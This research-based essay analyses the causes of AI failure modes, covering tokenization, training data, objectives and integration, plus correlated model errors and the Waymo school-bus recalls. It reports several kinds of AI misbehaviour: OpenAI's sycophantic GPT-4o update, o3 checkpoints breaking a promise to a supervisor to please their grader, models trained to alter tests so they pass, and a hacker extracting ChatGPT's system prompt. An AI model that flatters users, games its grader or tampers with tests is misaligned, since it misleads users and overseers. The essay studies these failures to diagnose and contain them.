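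On the long strings, separate tokens added 1.5 points without reasoning and 54.1 points with it. Reasoning lets the model keep a running count in writing, but the count is reliable only if the model can tell the letters apart. The failure can't be divided into a share due to tokens and a share due to the lack of reasoning, because the effect of each remedy depends on the other.

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, object that separators make prompts longer, add extra characters and make the text less like the training data, as well as changing the tokens. Uzan and Pinter instead left words of 4 to 10 letters intact and calculated how the accuracy of seven models correlated with properties of each word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. For counting a letter, the average correlation with the number of tokens was only −0.05, compared with −0.21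 for word length and −0.31 for the correct count. Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter. GPT-4o's accuracy at this fell as the token containing the letter got longer (about −0.25), and no other property they measured had a stronger correlation.

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for word puzzles. The number of letters predicted failure much better than the number of tokens, which had a detectable effect only for words of five or six letters. These results are correlations, and they can't replace an experiment because words differ in many ways at once. Still, they make it hard to blame tokenization alone for errors on ordinary words.

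A model that receives tokens instead of letters can still, in principle, count letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the numbers in its tokens. "Straw" has one and "berry" has two, so a model that had learned these two facts could add them. A model is more likely to learn such facts about common pieces of words than about random runs of a and b, which may be why the two kinds of experiment give different results.

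Some models even represent the right count internally but don't report it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models that had to answer immediately, without reasoning. The models chose among counts of 1, 2 and 3 and did little better than guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered 1. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal values could recover the right count from the early and middle stages of the calculation. To find which parts of the model affected the answer, the researchers copied internal values from one run into another. They found that a few parts near the end suppressed the right count. An inability to see letters therefore doesn't fully explain these models' errors.

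Current models have largely stopped miscounting letters in words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the strawberry problem as something that models had "until recently", and Queen and Zou classed miscounted letters among the findings that no longer hold. Developers fixed the error without removing tokenization, the part of the design that people blamed for it. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, gets around tokenization by spelling the word out.

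### Data: scattered errors and one consistent false rule

A developer who suspects that the training data caused a failure can, at least with a small model, train it again on different data. Krestnikov (2026) did this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* to find out which kinds of error a model picks up. He wrote 5,000 mathematics problems and put each into the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, while in the other the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Both versions had the same proportion of errors and the same format.

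The largest of the main models had 86 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After training on random errors, it gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one from its training text in 87.4 percent of cases. Krestnikov found that this measure exaggerates the model's preference for the truth.

A random error can take many forms, on average about 12 per problem. Suppose a model simply reproduces the training frequencies and gives 50 percent probability to the correct solution and 50 percent to errors. If it divides the second half equally among 12 wrong solutions, each gets about 4 percent. The correct solution then beats any one of them easily, though the model has no preference for being right. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

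share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

A model without a preference scores 50 percent. The model trained on random errors scored 59.0, and the one trained on the consistent false rules scored 48.8. The second score fell below 50 because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and the shortfall nearly vanished when Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length. The contrast between the two models is therefore real but much weaker than one would expect from the 87.4 percent figure. In the main experiment, the three smaller models showed no preference for the truth by this measure.

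Models trained on random errors also did better when they wrote their own solutions, solving 52.8 percent of new problems, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained on consistent errors. Part of this gap may have the same explanation as the 87.4 percent, since a correct answer can be the most probable one only because the wrong answers split the remaining probability.

When false rules outnumbered correct ones, the model followed the majority. The smallest model tested preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the examples were false, and in 90 percent when 80 percent were. Models didn't reject consistent errors in ordinary prose either. After training on a mix of unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs and ones in which every "France" had become "Japan", they didn't favour the originals.

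The one exception was a rule that spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the derivation correct. It lost to the truth, which had a share of 55.6 percent, and Krestnikov doesn't know why. He had proposed that models favour truth because it is easier to compress than a set of random errors. Two experiments designed to test this didn't support it, and he withdrew the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false rule. He had shown that the pattern of errors in the training data matters, but he hadn't identified the mechanism.

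If the result extends to large models, which Krestnikov doesn't claim, a mistake repeated across many websites is more likely to cause a failure mode than a larger number of unrelated typing errors. A model that had learned to write ab + c would make the same predictable kind of error on new problems, like the pupils who always subtract the smaller digit from the larger.

### Objective: the withdrawn GPT-4o update

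In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of the cause.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery further.

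The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Because OpenAI reversed all the changes at once, the rollback shows that something in the update caused the flattery, but not which change or combination of changes was responsible.

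To find out which change caused the flattery, the company could train versions of the model that each leave out one change. Adding the changes one at a time instead would miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. But if either of two changes is enough to cause flattery, leaving out just one will make no difference.

Explanations changed even within a week. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler one. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Fortune (2025) reported another explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who said he had extracted ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, before and after the withdrawal. He said he had found wording changes that could explain the flattery.

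OpenAI rewrote the system prompt as a quick remedy the night before it began withdrawing the update, so a difference between the old and new prompts doesn't show that the old wording caused the flattery. Even if the new prompt worked, the cause could still be training, because an instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery that a model learned in training. A proper test would run both the updated and earlier models with each prompt, then compare all four results.

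OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test specifically measured flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training, so it was poorly suited to detecting flattery that users rated highly.

### Objective: models that try to please their grader

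A model can also learn to aim at the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training and used an automatic grader to score the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to follow the developers' intentions. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

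They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means, and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then did a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

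| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. Both copies read about honesty, so comparing them largely removes this effect.

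The researchers gave the leaders the opposite preference because, when they described only one party's wishes in earlier trials, the models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same. A model that followed the grader in those trials might have thought it was doing what its developers wanted.

The experiment is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the late version did, because the researchers set those beliefs. The evidence that training on rewards created this sensitivity is less direct, because a late version differs from an early one in many ways, including its general ability. To check whether later versions react more to any belief about what someone wants, Højmark and colleagues ran further comparisons on harmless coding style choices. The influence of the grader's preferences tended to grow over four points in the training run. When the documents set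 users against company leaders, or either of them against European law, the gap between the two sides changed comparatively little.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by any means, including altering the tests. The grader's influence on one point of coding style, averaged over three comparisons, rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This supports the link with training. However, all the o3 results come from a single run, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The 87 percent does not measure how often the o3 that OpenAI released would break a promise.

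### Integration: agents that work together

In many current systems, several agents divide a job, and one agent's output becomes another's input. Cemri and colleagues (2025) created MAST, a widely used classification of the resulting failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 records of agents at work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 failure modes. These fall into three groups: faults in how the system is set up, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

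Such groups narrow the search for a cause but don't identify it. If a second agent writes a bad report from a first agent's notes, an evaluator can replace the notes with correct ones and run the second agent again. If the new report is good, that suggests the problem was in the notes or the way they were passed on. If it is also bad, that shows the second agent has a problem of its own, though the original notes may have been bad as well.

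A developer can also keep the agents and change how they work together. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the MAST failure modes presuppose a shared process and don't arise when every agent keeps its own record: losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation, and repeating steps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that estimated probabilities. When the agents criticised one another's estimates, they dropped a correct minority view under pressure to agree. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident probability without checking that earlier ones had found real evidence. The paper suggests that developers could predict such failures from the arrangement alone, but these are individual cases, and the same arrangement may often work well.

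### Integration: wrong answers from the serving software

Sometimes the model works correctly but other software spoils the result. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studied gateways, which are programs that pass an application's requests to models from different companies. One fault appeared when a gateway handled two requests from the same conversation at once.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot "I'm allergic to nuts" and, a second later, "I'm having six guests on Friday". Two processes each read the saved conversation before either has updated it, add one of the messages, get a reply from the model, and save the result. The process that finishes last overwrites the other's changes. If the allergy message is lost, the chatbot may later recommend an almond cake. The model didn't receive the allergy message with that request, though the user will probably think it forgot or reasoned badly.

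Pandey and Singh found the fault because conversations became less consistent when many ran at the same time. The gateway had reported every request as successful, so ordinary monitoring showed nothing wrong. An evaluator can test for this fault by sending the complete conversation directly to the model. If the model then avoids nuts, she should look at what the gateway sent. She can also process the messages one at a time and see whether the failure disappears.

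A second fault affected models that used several tools at once. The gateway sends the model's instructions to the tools in small pieces, each numbered to show which instruction it belongs to. When the gateway gave pieces of two instructions the same number, the receiving program joined them into one unusable command. A test of only the final result would have counted this as the model's failure.

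### A superseded policy with several causes

Several causes can contribute to the same failure, as in this imaginary case. A furniture shop has an assistant that searches the shop's documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model. On 1 March the shop shortens its return period from 60 to 30 days, but in April the assistant still tells many customers that they have 60 days.

The shop's engineer starts with the log of what the model received and returned. If it shows that the model never ran, the software probably sent a stored answer from February, and deleting that stored answer should solve the problem. If the model received only the old policy, the search is at fault, and improving the model's reasoning would not help much.

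In this case, the log shows that the model usually received both policies. The assistant's software splits documents into short passages, and the date was at the top of the page, so neither passage indicates when its policy applies. The engineer tries two changes, separately and together, on 100 questions about returns. She also asks 100 questions about opening hours to see whether the changes affect other errors.

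| Change | Wrong about returns | Wrong about opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 |
| Old policy removed from the search | 10 | 5 |
| Date added to every passage | 18 | 4 |
| Both | 8 | 5 |

Removing the old policy prevents 30 of the 40 errors, and adding dates prevents 22. Together they prevent 32, not 52, because most of the errors needed both an old passage and a missing date. The engineer therefore can't split the 40 errors by cause. Removing the old policy leaves 10 errors, and adding dates as well leaves 8. That difference is small enough to be chance, so dates may add nothing once the old policy is gone. They would still help the next time someone forgets to remove an old document.

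In the remaining eight cases, the model received only the new policy and still answered 60 days. The old policy had been on the shop's website for years, so the model may have learned it in training. To test this, the engineer replaces the shop's name with an invented one in both the question and the passage. If the errors disappear, the likely cause is what the model learned about the real shop. If they remain, the model may be defaulting to a common return period or misreading the passage. She should use many more than eight questions, since a few errors could disappear by chance.

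The model's training objective might also have contributed. The model could have pointed out that the two passages it received conflicted, but perhaps its training had rewarded definite answers. The engineer can add an instruction to report any disagreement between passages. If the model then does so, she has a useful remedy and knows that the model can detect the conflict, but she still doesn't know why it didn't report it before. To test whether the objective contributed, the model's developer would have to train two versions that differ only in how they are rewarded when sources conflict.

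### Whether the four sources are exclusive, and who can act

A failure can have causes in more than one of design, data, objective and integration. Invented birthdays, for instance, probably come both from facts that are rare in the training text and from tests that reward guessing. The boundaries can also be unclear. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are data, but once a developer uses them to score answers, they become part of the objective. The missing dates in the shop's passages could count as a design fault in the search software or as an integration fault in the assistant as a whole.

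Some failures have no single faulty part. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that accidents can result from interactions among controllers that all work as designed. For example, a conversation record that is safe with one process may lose messages with two, even if each follows its instructions exactly.

Pandey and Singh sort failures in serving software into categories, starting a new one where the mechanism of the failure, the people responsible for the code, and the appropriate fix all change together. This is practical for someone who has to decide whom to call, even if it doesn't divide every failure neatly.

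Usually only a model's developer can change its tokeniser, its original training data or the rewards it was trained on. A company that uses the model can often work around the resulting failures by letting the model reason for longer, connecting a calculator or adding an instruction, and if the model is open, the company can also train it further. Integration faults are generally easier to repair, if the company controls the software or can get its supplier to act. The furniture shop can delete its old policy the same afternoon. For the eight errors that remain, it can send the developer the questions and the exact passages the model received, so the developer doesn't have to rule out the shop's search first.

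## Why a predictable form matters in deployment

A company that can't remove the cause of a failure mode can still check the cases where the failure is likely. Suppose an insurer uses a model to process 10,000 claims a month, and the model gets 100 of them wrong. Seventy of these errors are among the 500 claims for treatment abroad, which are billed in a foreign currency. A clerk who reviews those 500 claims can catch all 70 errors. If the 100 errors were scattered at random, she would have to review about 7,000 claims to catch as many.

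The clerk finds an error in about one in seven foreign claims, but in only about one in 317 of the others. If a review costs $5, the insurer pays about $36 for each error she finds among the foreign claims and nearly $1,600 for each error among the rest. So if an uncorrected error costs the insurer $200, only the foreign claims are worth reviewing.

Checking can be worthwhile even where the model is usually right. It gets 86 percent of the foreign claims right, so their error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones) is 70/430, or 0.16. That is below the cutoff of 0.5 that Stringham and colleagues set for patterns worth teaching to users. But users have to remember every warning, while the insurer's database can pick out foreign bills automatically.

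### What the argument assumes

The case for preferring predictable errors to scattered ones has four premises:

- the operator can state the condition and recognise it in new cases;
- checking those cases costs less than reviewing everything;
- the check catches the failures;
- the failure mode stays the same between updates.

Some conditions are easy to state but hard to recognise. A database search can find bills in a foreign currency, but not "claims with a confusing medical history". Suppose a program that looks for such claims finds 80 percent of those in the risky group and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The clerk then reviews 875 claims, which contain about 57 errors, or one in 15. That is half the earlier rate, but still much better than the one in 100 she would find by choosing claims at random.

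The total amount of checking includes the reviews needed to discover the failure mode. If an evaluator has to examine 3,000 claims to find and confirm it, the insurer's total for the first month is 3,500 reviews, half of what random checking would take. After that, it needs only 500 a month. A small insurer with 500 claims a month would save only about 325 reviews each month, so it would take more than nine months to make up for the initial 3,000 reviews. By then the developer may well have replaced the model.

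A clerk can also review a wrong claim and miss the error. If she notices 80 percent of errors of every kind, she catches 56 in the foreign claims instead of 70, but random checking also catches 20 percent fewer. The comparison changes if the errors in the failure mode are harder to spot. Suppose the model converts bills at the exchange rate for the wrong date, which gives plausible amounts, and the clerk notices only 30 percent of these errors. She then catches 21 of them in 500 reviews. If she still notices 80 percent of scattered errors, she would need about 2,600 reviews to catch 21 of those, so the advantage of the predictable errors shrinks from fourteenfold to fivefold. An insurer that knows the form of the error can help her spot it by telling her to check the date of the exchange rate.

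Finally, although some failure modes last for years, an update can remove them or move the errors to other claims. If the 70 errors shift to a different 500 claims, the clerk will find only one or two a month among the foreign ones, which looks like an improvement. She can check whether the errors moved by also reviewing a random sample of the other claims. In a sample of 1,000, she should expect about three errors if the developer fixed the problem and about ten if the errors moved. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat all evidence of reliability as expiring when the model, its documents or its tools change, and recommend retesting whatever the change affects.

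### When recurring errors do more harm

Until someone discovers a failure mode, its recurring errors can be worse than scattered ones. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 customers who each submit ten claims. If the 100 errors are scattered, only about four customers will have two or more claims wrongly processed. But if all 500 foreign claims come from 50 people who live near a border, about 21 of them will have two or more errors. A customer who complains and resubmits the claim may well get the same wrong result.

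People can exploit a failure that recurs in a predictable form. If an expense-processing program approves 1 percent of false receipts at random, a cheat has to submit about 100 to get one through, and will probably attract attention. If it approves every false receipt in a certain format, anyone who discovers the format can use it repeatedly and tell others about it.

### When different models make the same mistake

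The insurer could use a second model to check the first. Suppose each model gets 100 of the 10,000 claims wrong, 60 of those claims are the same, and on 50 of them both models give the same wrong answer. If the clerk reviews only the claims on which the models disagree, she has only 90 to review and catches 50 of the first model's errors. She misses the other 50 because the models agree on them.

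*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this problem by taking the cases in which at least one model is wrong and calculating how often both give the same wrong answer. In the example, at least one model is wrong on 140 claims, so the result is 50/140, or 36 percent. It is the product of two shares:

(60/140) × (50/60) = 50/140

Both models were wrong in 60 of the 140 cases where at least one was wrong, and their answers matched in 50 of those 60.

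*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of real models, covering more than 350. It uses published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33 percent for random choice among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

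Models from the same developer or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for developer and design. A company that replaces both its main model and its checking model with more accurate ones will therefore have fewer errors, but the two models may share a larger proportion of them.

Comparing these figures with random choice exaggerates what the models have in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and two unrelated models could both choose the same one. Why the models make the same error matters little to the insurer, since the second model would approve it either way.

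The models in that comparison are now old, but the problem persists in later research. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Voting among models fails when they share errors, just as voting among repeated runs does. The vote also gave weak models the same weight as strong ones, which may explain part of the difference.

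*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3 percent of each. If each model were independently wrong 30 percent of the time, all 15 would be wrong on about one question in 70 million. No method of choosing among the models' answers can get these questions right. Estimates based on the average correlation between pairs of models were far too low, even with only one model per company. So an operator can't safely estimate how often 15 models will fail together from how often two do.

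Some shared errors are probably faults in the test. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose answer key lists B, although all four models answered D. The paper also found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. One of its comparisons had only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few to show that they agreed more than by chance.

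Forecasts appear to be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model estimated probabilities for 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research. But forecasters share some error because they are predicting the same events. If two forecasters each give an event a 70 percent chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by 70 points, even if they worked independently. The models may still be unusually similar, but a correlation of 0.77 overstates how much of their error comes from similar reasoning.

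When firms use models that make similar judgments, the same person can also be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, then simulated up to 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, since all the firms used the same description. But if the models underrate an applicant for the same bad reason, applying to more firms does little to help.

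The same correlations distort tests in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had each grader use its own answers as the answer key. Each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Evaluators who rely on such a grader may never find the failure modes it shares with the model they are testing.

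### How many failures make a defect

US vehicle-safety law has to distinguish a recurring problem from a few unrelated breakdowns. Under a 1966 Act, manufacturers must notify owners of safety defects, and since 1974 they have also had to repair them for free. The Act doesn't specify how many failures make a defect. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, addressed this question in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the "Wheels" case.

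General Motors (GM) had fitted about 810,000 wheels of one type to pickup trucks, and some of them broke. The company blamed owners who had overloaded the trucks, often with large campers, and argued that only failures in trucks used within its specified limits should count. The lower court had ruled that a large number of failures was enough, whatever the cause. The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions and held that a part has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as moderate overloading, but failures due to ordinary ageing and wear don't count.

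"Significant" means more than a trivial number. The court said that it depends on the component's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable components, and the part's importance to safety, and that it will not normally be a substantial percentage of all the components produced. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, or about one for every 1,900 wheels. Its statistician estimated that contacting every owner known to have reported a failure would have brought the total to 1,503, or about one in 540. The court considered this clearly a significant number.

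The government doesn't have to show why a part failed if the part should last as long as the vehicle. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the failures came from abuse it could not have foreseen, such as the court's example of loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds. GM's labelling made foreseeable misuse harder to define, because a plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, while the limit for trucks with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. Some owners' statements described heavy overloading, so the court sent the case back for further proceedings without deciding whether the wheels were defective.

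Like the definition of a failure mode, this legal test requires failures that recur under conditions someone can describe, compares their rate with that of similar parts, and doesn't require a known cause. The court allowed that a part might be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because people use the cars differently. Severity also matters under the law, though not under the definition, since a safety defect must create an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury.

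Evidence of a failure is harder to gather when no part breaks. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government had only circumstantial evidence of failures, which the court contrasted with the many broken wheels in an earlier case. Software failures leave no broken parts either, so investigators depend on video, logs and reports from people who saw what happened.

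### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled 3,067 vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. In its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that a car would slow or stop for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again too early.

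The software had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved on. The filing states when the failure happens, what form it takes and what caused it.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with this behaviour, but it estimated that 100 percent of the vehicles had the defect. Some wheels in a faulty batch may crack while others last, but every car running the same software has the same fault, even if it never encounters a school bus. Waymo chose to issue the recall, so no court had to rule on whether 12 citations were a significant number.

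NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after media reports. In its letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked for the failure mechanism and the failure mode as separate items. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a number needed to calculate a failure rate from a list of incidents. Waymo's recall filing doesn't include this number.

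Waymo installed new software between 5 and 17 November 2025, before it announced the recall. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after the installation was complete. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service and considered its fixes sufficient.

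At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash. To a bystander, the failure would have looked much like the earlier ones, but changing the rule about blocking buses could not have prevented it.

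In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the software. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says that the total number isn't public and that such a review is not a finding against the company.

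A majority of incidents after the fix doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first event Waymo identified. Counting the stopped buses that the cars encountered before and after the update would give much stronger evidence.

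### Failures that fit no known form

An operator who knows which conditions cause a failure can avoid them even without a repair. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after they entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. It had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). The company had already filed a recall in July over cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA, 2026, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*).

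Operators can avoid only the failure conditions that someone has identified. In the insurer's case, 30 errors remain among the 9,500 claims outside the risky group, and some may be isolated mistakes that follow no predictable pattern. Pan and colleagues recommend designing systems so that failures are detectable, recoverable and limited in severity, which doesn't require knowing in advance what form they will take.

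Limits on what a system can do also limit the damage. If the insurer's model can pay out no more than $500 at a time without a person's approval, 30 wrong payments cost at most $15,000, whatever caused them. But an update might produce the same wrong payment a thousand times in one afternoon, so the insurer also needs a daily limit that stops payments until someone has reviewed them. For agents, Pan and colleagues recommend the minimum necessary permissions and checks that the agent can't switch off. For example, a coding agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even in a way nobody foresaw.

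Monitoring has to include cases that seem safe. If the clerk reviews 300 ordinary claims a month, she will usually find about one error. That is too few to reveal a pattern, but if an update raised the error rate to 5 percent, she would expect 15 and notice at once. A second agent built on the same model is a poor substitute for the clerk, because both agents may fail on the same claims. A different kind of check is safer, such as a program that compares every payment with the amount on the bill. The model should also be able to pass a claim to a person when it lacks the necessary information, which Pan and colleagues count as reliable behaviour.

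Recovery depends on records and copies that the system can't alter. If the insurer keeps the previous version of its software, it can restore that version after a bad update. If it logs what the model received and decided, the clerk who finds a new kind of error can search for earlier claims with the same features and correct those too.

Unlike a wrong payment, a collision with a child can't be corrected later. Operators often require a person's approval before any action that can't be undone, but this helps only if the person judges the situation better than the system does. In Austin, for example, the car had already stopped for the school bus when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.
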